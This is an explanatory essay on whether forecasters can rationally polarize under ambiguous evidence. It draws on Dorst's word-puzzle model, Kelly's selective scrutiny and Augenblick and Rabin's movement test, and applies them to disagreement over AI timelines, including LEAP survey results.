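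People can be in this position even if they don't know which side they will join. In an example from Dorst, Nathan gives a 50% chance to each of two claims, that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between them, so he also gives a 50% chance that they are either both true or both false. He is about to become interested in politics, and he knows that most people end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he gives each of these outcomes a 40% chance, and expects to be at least 70% confident in whichever pair he adopts. Then he expects his confidence that the claims are both true or both false to rise from 50% to at least 56% on average. He could try to avoid the violation by linking the claims more closely now, but Dorst proves that this won't help if he still expects his opinions on the two to move together and doesn't expect to think the claims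 are less closely linked later.

Dorst thinks people who change their minds in foreseeable ways may be responding correctly to ambiguous evidence, which is evidence where the rational response is uncertain. Most psychologists would conclude that these people are being irrational.

### A search that may have missed something

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle in which you try to fill in the blanks to make an English word. P_A_ET can be completed as "planet". P_G_ER has no answer, but it is hard to be sure of that after a few seconds. Someone who finds a word knows exactly how confident to be, while someone who doesn't may wonder whether she has overlooked something obvious.

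Haley wants to know whether a fair coin landed heads. She gets a word puzzle that has a solution if the coin landed heads and no solution if it landed tails. She has seven seconds to work on it, and when there is a solution, she finds it half the time. The table compares how confident she should then be in heads under a standard Bayesian model and under Dorst's model.

| What happens | Chance | Standard model | Dorst's model |
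|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

In the standard model, all Haley learns from a failed search is that it failed. Her confidence falls to 1/3, which exactly balances the chance of a jump to certainty. In Dorst's model, she is also sensitive to hints that a word exists, such as a familiar run of letters. If there is a word that she misses, the rational confidence is 2/3. But she can't tell for certain whether she has picked up such a hint, so after a failed search she can't be sure whether she should be at 1/3 or 2/3. Her average is now:

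$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{7}{12}$$

She starts at 50% and expects to end at about 58% on average. If there is a word, her confidence rises by 33 percentage points on average, and if there isn't, it falls by only 17. Her confidence always moves toward the truth, but it moves further when the truth is heads.

Dorst uses an example to explain why her confidence should be as high as 2/3 even though she has found nothing. In it, we fail to solve _E_RT, drop to 1/3 confidence, and then hear someone whisper "heart". We would probably feel that we should have seen it. We knew the word all along, so in some sense what we knew supported a higher confidence than we had.

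### What the theorems say about ambiguity

To separate this kind of change from ordinary bias, Dorst uses a test called the *value of evidence*. An update passes if, before making it, a person would rather leave any decision to her updated self than make it now. This is equivalent to two other tests that Bayesians often use. The first is that she expects her estimates to be at least as accurate after the update, on every question and by every reasonable measure of accuracy. The second is that nobody can offer her a set of bets, on terms fixed in advance, that she would accept and be certain to lose money on.

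Two theorems connect this test to the martingale property:

1. If the evidence is never ambiguous, an update has value exactly when it satisfies the martingale property.
2. If the evidence is ambiguous, an update can have value and still violate the martingale property.

Haley's update in Dorst's model illustrates the second theorem. It gives her the same confidence as the standard update in two of the three cases and a more accurate one in the third, so she has good reason to prefer it. The first theorem implies that anyone who defends foreseeable change as rational must either accept ambiguity or give up the value of evidence. According to Dorst, earlier models that allowed such change gave up the value of evidence, which leaves them open to the charge that they describe bias rather than rational change.

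### How a hundred good steps can lead astray

After a single search, Haley's confidence is as likely to fall as to rise, so she can foresee only the average change. She needs many searches to be nearly sure which way her confidence will move.

Suppose she does 100 of these puzzles, each about a different coin. She will probably find about 25 words, miss about 25, and get about 50 puzzles without a solution. Her average confidence in heads will then be about 58%. Because the coins are independent, she will be about 97% confident that more than half of them landed heads, up from 46% at the start. Thomas does the same task, except that his puzzles have solutions when the coin lands tails. He ends up about 2% confident that more than half landed heads. Both could have foreseen nearly all of this before the first puzzle.

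Haley's whole chain of updates can't satisfy the full value of evidence. If she is 90% sure that she will end up at least 90% confident of something, and she trusts her future self on every question, she should already be at least 81% confident of it. Dorst also proves that if every update in a chain satisfies the full value of evidence, the whole chain does too, so at least one of Haley's updates must fail to satisfy it.

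In Dorst's solution, she forgets the letters after each search but remembers how confident she was. While she could still see the letters, she could wonder whether 1/3 or 2/3 was the right response. Without them, she has nothing better to go on than the confidence she ended up with, so she keeps it and stops doubting it. This removes the old ambiguity and makes the next search worth doing.

Forgetting anything violates the full test, because a person who forgets what she had for lunch becomes less accurate about it. Dorst therefore proposes a weaker standard, under which an update is rational if it has value for the questions the person *should* care about. Haley should care about how the coins landed and whether she found each word. Forgetting the letters doesn't change her opinions on these questions, so each step meets the weaker standard, but the steps taken together do not, because at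 the start she would rather do one search than commit to a hundred.

The gap between Haley and Thomas also lasts after each learns what the other thinks. Haley expected Thomas to end up doubting that most coins landed heads, so she learns almost nothing from hearing that he does. They can narrow the gap by listing the words they found, if they still remember them.

### The experiment with word searches and urns

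Dorst tested whether people drift apart like this. He recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. He varied the direction of the evidence, so that a solvable puzzle meant heads for some people, as for Haley, and tails for others. He also varied the kind of evidence, giving some people word puzzles and others draws from an urn. Everyone saw evidence about four coins.

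The urns controlled for the possibility that people react too little to weak evidence. If the coin landed one way, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour, and if it landed the other way, neither marble was black. A black marble therefore showed that the coin had landed the first way. Any other marble was only weak evidence, but the right response to it was clear, because it should have lowered the person's confidence in the first outcome from 1/2 to 1/3.

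| Average confidence in heads | Strong evidence possible only for heads | Strong evidence possible only for tails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn draws | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was clearly larger with word puzzles than with urns. But one of Dorst's six predictions was that people in Haley's position would be more confident of heads than the matching urn group, and that difference was not statistically significant.

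The average of 57.7% is also close to the model's 7/12 partly by luck. After puzzles with no solution, people were still about 50% confident that there was one, whereas the model implies 33%. After puzzles with a solution, they were about 67% to 75% confident, whereas the model implies 83%. A standard Bayesian could say that people didn't lower their confidence after a failed search, and that they made this mistake less with urns because the instructions told them what the urns contained, whereas with a word puzzle they had to guess how often they would have found a word.

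Dorst tried to test the mechanism directly. If people are sensitive to hints, those who miss a word should be more confident that there is one than those whose puzzle has no solution. Among people who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% when there was a word and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people who said they had found a word were not very confident in it, so Dorst then counted only those reporting 100% confidence as having found one. With this change, which he had not planned in advance, the figures were 52% and 45%, and the difference was statistically significant.

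The experiment is good evidence that someone who knows the set-up can predict which way people's beliefs will shift. It is much weaker evidence that beliefs shift because people respond rationally to ambiguity, and it didn't test whether participants could predict their own shifts.

### From missing words to flaws in a study

Many people look for flaws in studies, and experiments have found that people examine unwelcome evidence for longer. Philosophers call this habit *selective scrutiny*. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, argues that it can leave people with reasonable beliefs even when it moves their views further apart.

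Kelly imagines Socrates offering Cebes an argument that people have immortal souls, which Cebes doesn't believe. In one version, Cebes dismisses the argument on the grounds that its conclusion is false, which Kelly considers plainly dogmatic. In another, his disbelief makes him examine the argument so closely that he notices a word changes meaning halfway through. His reason for rejecting the argument is then this flaw rather than his disbelief, and the flaw would be just as good a reason if a believer had found it.

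The same goes for alternative explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A supporter of the death penalty may accept deterrence as the explanation and stop looking, while an opponent looks for another explanation and perhaps finds one. How strongly the figures support deterrence depends partly on which rival explanations a person has thought of. The two people therefore have the same data but no longer have the same evidence in the wider sense, which includes the flaws and rival explanations they know about. Kelly uses this point to answer the objection that rational belief shouldn't depend on the order in which people happen to read things. The order affects what they go on to discover, and their beliefs should depend on what they discover.

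But Kelly limits this defence to people who don't know that they search harder for flaws on one side. If a friend tells you only bad things about Leopold, you can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn that your friend has been leaving out the good things. Similarly, people who know that their scrutiny is uneven should become less confident in the beliefs that have benefited from it.

Dorst disagrees, because he thinks looking for a flaw in a study is like doing a word search. Someone who finds a flaw has clear evidence, but someone who doesn't is left unsure whether the study is sound or she missed something. She can therefore know that her scrutiny is lopsided, expect it to push her opinion in one direction, and still be rational.

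Dorst also explains why someone who wants only the truth would search this way. A failed search is less informative than a successful one, so if she has time to check only one of two studies, it makes sense to check the one she is more likely to debunk. In *Why Rational People Polarize*, he suggests this will usually be the study that contradicts her opinion, because she has reason to think evidence against her view is misleading. People also tend to be better at spotting errors in arguments for conclusions they reject. In Dorst's simulations, two groups with this difference in skill both started at 50% and moved steadily apart when they always checked whichever study they expected to learn more from.

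### Two experts and one demonstration

Suppose an AI company publishes a demonstration in which its system completes a month-long research project. Hugo, who gives short timelines a 25% chance, looks for signs that the demonstration overstates the system's ability, such as unreported human help or one lucky run chosen from fifty. Iris, who gives short timelines a 75% chance, looks for signs that it understates the system's ability, such as poor tools or a grader who rejected correct work.

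Each forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the demonstration has the kind of flaw they are looking for, and each would find such a flaw half the time if it were there. Hugo would give short timelines a 20% probability if he knew the demonstration had the kind of flaw he is looking for, and 30% if he knew it didn't. These numbers come from one of Dorst's examples, about a study of gun ownership.

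| Hugo's search | Chance | Standard model | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| He finds a flaw | 1/4 | 20% | 20% |
| He misses a flaw | 1/4 | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| There is no flaw | 1/2 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Average | | 25% | 24.2% |

If Iris's numbers mirror Hugo's, she expects her estimate to rise from 75% to 75.8%. One demonstration therefore widens the expected gap between them by less than two percentage points. Ambiguity of this kind might explain how two experts move further apart over several years of reading papers, but it can't explain why they draw dramatically opposite conclusions from a single result.

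If Hugo finds unreported human help and shows it to Iris, she has the same reason he does to discount the demonstration. They may well agree about every demonstration they discuss and still disagree about timelines, because their overall views reflect hundreds of checks that neither can recall. Exchanging notes after each paper would work better than debating timelines at the end of the year, if the notes also record the searches that found nothing.

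### Failing to find something is evidence too

Dorst has continued to develop these ideas, and MIT News reported in March 2025 that he was writing a book. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a detailed reply posted on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard view. On that view, Haley can say beforehand how likely she is to find a word if there is one, so she knows how to interpret a failed search. Any hints she notices are more evidence, and she can work out in advance how to interpret them too.

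Suppose a puzzle "feels solvable" to Haley in 80% of the cases where she misses a word and in 20% of those where there is none. If she has the feeling after a failed search, her credence that there is a word should be 2/3, just as in Dorst's model. But if she doesn't have it, her credence should be 1/9, and her average credence across all outcomes, including successful searches, is 1/2 again. A standard Bayesian who raises her credence when she gets a hint has to lower it enough when she doesn't to keep the average unchanged, whereas the credence of Dorst's Haley never falls below 1/3.

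Dorst would reply that she can't be certain whether she had the feeling. He compares this to humility, which a person can have without being sure of it. That seems true of experts, who can rarely list everything that influenced their judgement of a paper. But it doesn't show that their judgement follows the pattern of the numbers in the table, and the only direct test of that had unclear results.

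A comment on the post adds a betting argument. Before the search, a trader pays Haley 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. After the search, the trader buys a second contract from her that pays a dollar for tails, at the price that matches her new opinion. Together the contracts always pay a dollar, and on average they cost less. With the numbers in Dorst's model, the trader gains 50 cents if Haley finds a word, gains 17 cents if she misses one that is there, and loses 17 cents if there is no word. The profit isn't certain, but it averages about 8 cents a search, so over a few hundred searches the trader would almost certainly come out ahead. If Haley understood this, she would have a reason to distrust her own prices. The argument doesn't contradict Dorst's theorem, which concerns bets on terms fixed in advance.

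### Whether forgetting is innocent

The argument for near-certain polarization depends on Haley forgetting the letters. Dorst is surely right that forgetting last Tuesday's lunch isn't irrational. Forgetting the letters is different, because they were the only thing that could have helped Haley check whether 2/3 was too high, and the coins are what she cares about. Forgetting them doesn't change her opinion at that moment, but it removes her reason to doubt it.

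Dorst anticipates part of this objection. He suspects that his result would disappear if Haley had to expect greater accuracy both about the coins and about what it is rational to believe about them. He replies that if she cares only about the coins, nobody can fault her for taking a step she expects to make her more accurate about them. Readers who reject this weaker standard, which considers only accuracy about the coins, can still accept his earlier result that a single search can rationally push someone in a direction she expects on average. They only have to deny that a long chain of such searches can be rational when its outcome is almost certain from the start.

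Experts can partly choose whether the assumption holds for them. Dorst stipulates that Haley forgets the letters, but Hugo can keep a file on each paper, recording the checks he made and the doubts that remained.

### Correcting for a lopsided search

Kelly advised people who know their search is lopsided to correct for it. Dorst answers that Haley doesn't know which opinions to hold less confidently. She is sure about the words she found, and for each of the other coins her current confidence seems to her the best available, so lowering her confidence in any of these opinions would seem to make her less accurate.

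That is true when she considers the coins one at a time after searching, but she could adopt a rule beforehand. Suppose she decides to take 11 percentage points off her confidence after every failed search. When she misses a word she now ends at 5/9 instead of 2/3, and when there is none she ends at 2/9 instead of 1/3. To compare accuracy, take the gap between her confidence and the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails), square it, and average over the possible outcomes:

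| How Haley responds | Average confidence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't search | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| Standard model | 1/2 | 0.167 |
| Dorst's model | 7/12 | 0.083 |
| Dorst's model with the correction | 1/2 | 0.074 |

The correction makes her more accurate on average and removes the foreseeable drift. To apply it, she needs to know only that her search failed and what confidence she would otherwise have reported. In a footnote, Dorst excludes this correction by assuming that her only options are to keep her old opinion, switch to some fixed opinion or accept the ambiguous update.

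Kelly's advice seems right for anyone who knows roughly how large the drift is. Hugo should add about one percentage point to his probability of short timelines each time he looks for a flaw and finds none. In practice he will have only a vague idea of how much to correct, and correcting too much would make him less accurate. A forecaster who has never noticed the drift cannot correct for it. Dorst's theory is most convincing as an account of such people, which is close to Kelly's own conclusion.

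### Storing unclear evidence as support

In both Dorst's model and the one by Fryer and colleagues, evidence that is hard to interpret leads to lasting polarization. In Dorst's model, Haley's confidence moves toward the truth on every search. People in the Fryer model instead read each unclear signal as support for what they already believe, even though the signal carries no information. Dorst points out that they lose information about the question on which they polarize, so their updates fail even his weaker standard.

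Fryer and colleagues show that if someone has to act at once on an unclear signal, interpreting it in line with her current belief is close to the best she can do. The harm comes later, when she counts that interpretation as evidence. If clear signals are right two times in three, permanent polarization becomes possible once more than a quarter of signals are unclear. A patient person can largely avoid polarization by interpreting unclear signals at random for a long initial period, and only then using her beliefs to interpret them.

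They also ran an online experiment in which 608 people read six summaries of real research on climate change and six on the death penalty. People at opposite ends of the range of prior beliefs differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summaries. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but everyone had two chances to do so, and random changes of mind would also take many people further from the average. Beliefs about climate change became significantly more spread out, while beliefs about the death penalty did not.

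AI analysts risk the same error because they often have to comment on a new model within hours. Suppose an analyst with short timelines writes "consistent with rapid progress" about a release that would have been equally likely under slow progress. This may be reasonable as a quick guess. But if she counts each such note as evidence a year later, she makes the mistake that Fryer and colleagues describe. She could have avoided it by writing "unclear" beside the guess.

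## How to tell rational divergence from bias

Outsiders usually see only how a forecast changed, not the searches, doubts and forgotten notes behind it. Suppose that after every major AI model release, Freya raises her probability of transformative AI by the end of 2030 and Jonas lowers his. Many people would conclude that at least one of them must be biased.

### The argument from repeated divergence

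Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. After every release so far, Freya has moved up and Jonas has moved down.
2. Each would have moved the same way whatever the release had shown.
3. A standard Bayesian can't move the same way whatever the evidence shows, because that would break the martingale property.
4. So neither Freya nor Jonas is a standard Bayesian.
5. Only standard Bayesians are rational.
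6. So Freya and Jonas are both irrational.

The claim about what a standard Bayesian can do is a theorem, but it is open to doubt whether only standard Bayesians are rational, since Dorst thinks ambiguous evidence creates exceptions. The crucial premise is that each forecaster would have moved in the same direction whatever the release had shown. That doesn't follow from their record, which covers only the results that occurred. If a model had performed poorly, Freya might have cut her probability sharply.

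A single divergence is therefore weak evidence of bias. *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (Bullock, 2009) shows that Bayesians need not agree more as they learn, though students of public opinion have often assumed they must. Bullock concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. According to Bullock, most partisans aren't Bayesians, but they react to new information surprisingly like Bayesians.

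Looking only at releases can also make rational updating look like bias. Freya can raise her forecast after every release and still be a good Bayesian if she lowers it during quiet months, just as a year without the Riemann proof would have lowered Nora's forecast. Jonas could rationally do the opposite if, like Karl, he thinks companies announce more when progress stalls.

Long runs of updates in one direction can also be rational. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he has a 50% chance of getting through the last ten days without a gaffe, an observer's probability that he will win rises after each day without one, and half the time it rises ten days in a row. Someone who expects AI progress to continue unless it meets a major obstacle is in a similar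 position.

The size of the total change is a better test for bias than the length of the run. If Freya starts at 60%, she can't give herself more than a 67% chance of ever reaching 90%, because her average future probability would then be above 60%. In general, a Bayesian's chance of rising from one probability to a higher one is at most the lower divided by the higher. Suppose Freya goes from 60% to 90%, while Jonas falls from 30% to 10%. His probability of the opposite outcome rises from 70% to 90%, so by the same rule he could have given that change a chance of up to 78%. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 80, yet both could have thought their own change likely beforehand.

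### Comparing movement with certainty gained

Forecasters who regularly publish probabilities leave more to examine. The test that Augenblick and Rabin published in 2021 uses only the forecasts, so nobody has to judge what each release really meant. The idea is that changing one's mind should, on average, make one more certain. If a forecaster's probabilities run from p₀ to p_T, the test compares two quantities:

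$$\text{Movement} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2$$

$$\text{Fall in uncertainty} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

The product p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 for someone at 50% and zero for someone who is certain. For a Bayesian, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. To see why, take a single step from p to q and subtract one from the other:

$$(q-p)^2 - \bigl[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\bigr] = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

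By the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when a forecast moves toward 50% and negative when the forecast moves away.

Here are three forecasters over three releases:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freya | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.030 | 0.150 |
| Jonas | 30%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 0.015 | 0.120 |
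| Greta | 50%, 75%, 50%, 75% | 0.188 | 0.063 |

Greta moves a lot for the certainty she gains, while Freya and Jonas gain a lot of certainty with little movement. But three releases are far too few to show that any of them is biased. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07. Each of Greta's swings adds 0.0625, so she would need 34 of them to exceed that. There is no corresponding minimum for a steady drift like Freya's, because the observer who watches the politician avoid gaffes can become certain with almost no movement.

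Pooling many forecasts gives the test more power and can help distinguish one bias from another. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who give too much weight to their prior opinions tend to change their beliefs too little for the certainty they gain. People who overreact to news, or forget what they learned earlier, change their beliefs too much. So if forecasters often polarized because they clung to their prior opinions, we would expect too little movement in their forecasts.

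The 2019 version of the paper reports the opposite. Its 3,408 volunteers, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, moved their forecasts 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. That figure includes a final jump to the known outcome, which is very large for a stubborn forecaster who turns out to be wrong. Without the jump, the excess was 32%. Moving too much also looks like a personal trait, since people who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Stubbornness doesn't seem to have been these volunteers' main fault, though they weren't forecasting AI.

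Forecasters who each move in the right direction can still end up too far apart if they overreact to the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. Most AI releases are probably weak evidence about timelines. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and see ten minor releases. One assigns each release a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the other assigns 0.9, so they should end at 86% and 26%. If both count every release twice, they end at 97% and 11%, and the gap between them is about 87 points instead of 60.

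The movement test is poor at catching a slow drift toward one answer. A forecaster who climbs from 20% to 80% in sixty one-point steps has a movement of 0.006 and no fall in uncertainty, so the two almost match. A simpler check, whether forecasts rise on average over many people and questions, works better here. Many forecasters publish a median arrival date, but neither check works on medians because Bayes' rule doesn't require a median to stay the same on average. The probability also has to concern a fixed deadline, because "within ten years" becomes a different claim every year.

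### What forecasters should expect of each other

Kartik and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two Bayesians who share likelihoods both expect evidence to narrow the gap between their averages. In a simple case, each person's new average is a fixed mix of the old average and the evidence. Suppose Freya's average date for transformative AI is 2032, Jonas's is 2048, and both give the next piece of evidence a quarter of the weight. Freya expects the evidence to point to 2032 on average, so she expects Jonas to move to 2044. By the same reasoning, Jonas expects her to move to 2036. Both expect the gap to shrink from 16 years to 12, but each expects the other to move. If the evidence were conclusive, both would expect the gap to vanish.

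If the gap between two forecasters keeps growing as they see the same evidence, either they assign different likelihoods to that evidence, they have seen an unusual run of it, or at least one of them is updating badly. We can't tell which from the gap alone.

Freya may expect new evidence to bring Jonas's opinion closer to hers and still doubt that it will make his opinion more accurate. The philosopher Bernhard Salow argues that ideal Bayesians should sometimes expect others to form worse opinions after seeing more evidence, even if everyone agrees on the likelihoods. Suppose Freya is 99% sure of some claim and Jonas is 90% sure, and a test gives the right answer two times in three. Freya expects the test to raise Jonas's probability slightly, to 90.4% on average. But she also expects his average squared error to grow from 0.018 to 0.020. If the claim is true, a misleading result would lower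 his probability to 82%, while a correct one would raise it only to 95%.

### Writing down likelihoods before the release

All of these checks use changes in someone's forecasts to infer how they read evidence. Asking them beforehand is more direct. Suppose Jonas, who now puts 10% on short timelines, writes that the next model has a 50% chance of passing some benchmark score if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. He has then committed to moving to 22% if the model passes and to 6% if it doesn't.

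The model passes, and Jonas stays at 10% because he suspects that the test questions leaked into the training data. He may be right. But if he knew beforehand that leaks happen, that possibility was one of the reasons he gave a high score a 20% chance under long timelines, and he can't count it again to cancel the update. He needs new evidence that the questions on this test leaked.

According to *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017), many earlier studies had suggested that voters learn in a biased way, but none had fully measured every input to Bayes' rule, so the size of the bias remained uncertain.

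Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, dealt with this by using evidence of known strength. In the first of two studies, 501 American adults gave probabilities for 16 political claims, half favourable to each party. After each answer the computer displayed "TRUE" or "FALSE", and participants knew it was right two times in three. Someone who gave a claim a 60% probability and then saw "TRUE" should therefore move to 75%. In the second study, the researchers also measured how informative people thought these signals were.

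Tappin and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. They found little evidence for some psychologists' suspicion that clever partisans disagree the most because they are better at explaining away unwelcome facts. This is mildly reassuring about AI experts, though the evidence in the study was a single word from a computer, which is much easier to interpret than a benchmark report.

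Writing likelihoods down doesn't make them good. A forecaster could give every result the same chance under short and long timelines, and then never change their forecast without breaking any rule. But the numbers also imply a prediction about each result. Jonas's numbers, for example, implied a 23% chance that the model would pass. After a few dozen such predictions, we can compare the predicted chances with how often the results occurred.

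### Reversing the result

Another check is to ask whether a forecaster would have judged the method the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried this with the materials from the death-penalty experiment. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. The second instruction corrected much more of the bias.

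Forecasters can easily check their own reasoning for bias. For example, a sceptic who says that freelance projects are too well defined to show general ability could ask whether they would have thought of the same objection if AI had failed at the projects.

The reversal test is harder to use to show that someone else is biased, because an honest Bayesian doesn't always pass it. Suppose Jonas is 90% sure of long timelines and 80% sure that a new benchmark is sound. A sound benchmark has a 90% chance of a low score if timelines are long and a 10% chance if they are short. An unsound one has a 50% chance in either case. After a low score, Jonas should be 87% sure that the benchmark is sound, and after a high score only 59% sure. Someone who also starts at 80% but is undecided about timelines should stay there after either score.

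So Jonas should rate the same method quite differently depending on the result, and only a difference larger than 28 points would suggest bias. If he made himself give the same rating both times, he would be overcorrecting. Measuring his bias requires knowing his prior first.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that many experiments can't isolate the effect of political motives. In a common design, researchers describe a study's methods identically to everyone but switch its conclusion to suit one political side or the other. This changes how welcome the study is, but it also changes other things that affect people's reasoning.

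### When honest priors and wishful thinking look alike

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues discuss a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan. He told some Americans that people who accept climate change score higher on a test of open-minded thinking, and told others that climate sceptics score higher. People on each political side rated the test as more valid when told their own side did well on it, and this tendency was strongest among those who scored highest. Motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes shape their judgement, could explain this result, but so could the different experiences and beliefs about the issue that people on the left and right already have. Someone who already believes, for whatever reason, that climate sceptics are closed-minded has grounds to doubt a test that ranks them as open-minded.

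The same ambiguity affects AI forecasts. An engineer who has seen the questions of three benchmarks leak might dismiss a high score on a fourth, and so might a professor who has built a career on predicting slow progress. If both lower their forecasts by the same amount, their published numbers could be identical. No analysis of those numbers could then show which of them reasoned honestly, because different priors and motivated reasoning can produce the same data.

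Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the motive while keeping the evidence the same. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on the fact that a Bayesian should reach the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. In their first study, people read reasons for and against real American ballot proposals, and learned which party tended to support each proposal either before or after reading the reasons. If party loyalty had biased their reading, the endorsements should have had more influence when they came first, but they didn't.

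In the second study, Little and Nunnari left the parties out and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. When people knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. The larger gap suggests that people read the information differently once they knew which side they had to defend. Order can affect memory for other reasons, but the contrast between the two studies makes arguing a likely cause.

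Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to this bias than ordinary voters. Well-known AI forecasters could be at similar risk, because many of them defend a position in essays and interviews and already have a side when a new model comes out. They could protect themselves by assessing a benchmark's method before they look at the scores.

Little and Nunnari also describe an experiment by Michael Thaler (2024) that keeps people's priors from affecting how much they should trust a message. In an AI version, we would ask Jonas for his median forecast of a benchmark score. Suppose he says 40%. A source of unknown reliability then tells him that the true score is above 40%. He thought "above" and "below" equally likely, so a reliable source and an unreliable one were equally likely to say this, and his trust in the source shouldn't change. If he trusts the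 source less than he would have if it had said "below", his prior doesn't explain the difference. Thaler's participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

### Coherent updating and reasonable priors

If Jonas passes all these tests, his beliefs are *coherent* as far as anyone can tell, meaning they fit together as the rules of probability require. They may still be unreasonable. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that AI companies stage all their results can update flawlessly for years and learn almost nothing from those results.

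Coherence can't prevent this because Bayes' rule doesn't determine people's starting assumptions. Almost any change of mind is coherent given suitable likelihoods. Jonas's fall from 30% to 10% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.26, so he must think the releases were nearly four times as probable if transformative AI is far away as if it is near. To judge whether that opinion is sensible, we have to ask what he knows about AI companies that would support it.

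Augenblick and Rabin show that their movement test reveals little about whether forecasters started from the right prior. They simulated people who updated correctly but began at 60% when the right prior was 50%. Even with 100 series of forecasts, the test flagged the error only 6% of the time, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate for perfect Bayesians. A simpler test for drift in one direction flagged it 52% of the time, because the evidence gradually corrected the starting error. Someone who responds correctly to imagined evidence can also pass the movement test, so detecting her error requires comparing her forecasts with what actually happened.

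Bias can also enter before forecasters start updating. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motivation may affect which parts of their existing information people consider relevant, rather than how they evaluate new information in isolation. If so, a forecaster could choose a convenient background model and then apply it honestly, and a test of the updating would not detect the bias.

A good record doesn't guarantee coherence either. The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning throughout a game. Augenblick and Rabin describe these estimates as well calibrated, meaning teams given an 80% chance win about 80% of the time. Yet the estimates move about 7% too little for the certainty they gain, so they can't all come from correct updating. A calibration check can miss this because it compares each forecast with the outcome, not with the forecasts before it.

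Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires beyond coherence. Some accept any coherent starting point, and others add a rule, such as spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. For AI timelines, though, the result depends on whether the probability is spread over years or over amounts of computing power, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. Freya and Jonas therefore have to defend their starting points with reasons an undecided person could weigh, such as how long earlier technologies took to change the economy, or how well the same background model predicted last year's results.

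## Whether AI forecasters have in fact moved apart

Real pairs like the fictional Freya and Jonas, who always move in opposite directions, are hard to find. In the few records that follow the same forecasters over time, most people moved in the same direction in any given period, sometimes towards earlier dates and sometimes towards later ones. Some gaps widened, but rarely because one side became more confident and the other less. None of these records includes the same people's probabilities from just before and just after a major release, so they are only indirect evidence of how forecasters respond to a single result.

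### A panel that answered the same question twice

The best record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

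The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for each group. For experts and superforecasters, it covers the 264 people who answered both times. The gaps follow by subtraction:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 |
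| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Gap between superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 |

All three groups raised their forecasts, which is parallel updating. The gap between the two specialist groups halved, while the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. The public may have seen less of the evidence, in which case the wider gap is weak evidence of how people interpret evidence they share.

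Averages can hide movement in both directions. Of the participants, 74% ended within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Whether those who moved furthest polarized depends on where they started. Two panelists who start at 6 and 8 and move 1.5 points in opposite directions could end further apart, at 4.5 and 9.5, or closer together, at 7.5 and 6.5. The institute could find out which is more common by comparing the spread of answers in the two surveys.

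The institute asked its question about dates only once, so the answers can't show whether anyone's timelines changed. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Expertise is therefore a poor guide to which camp someone is in, since the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

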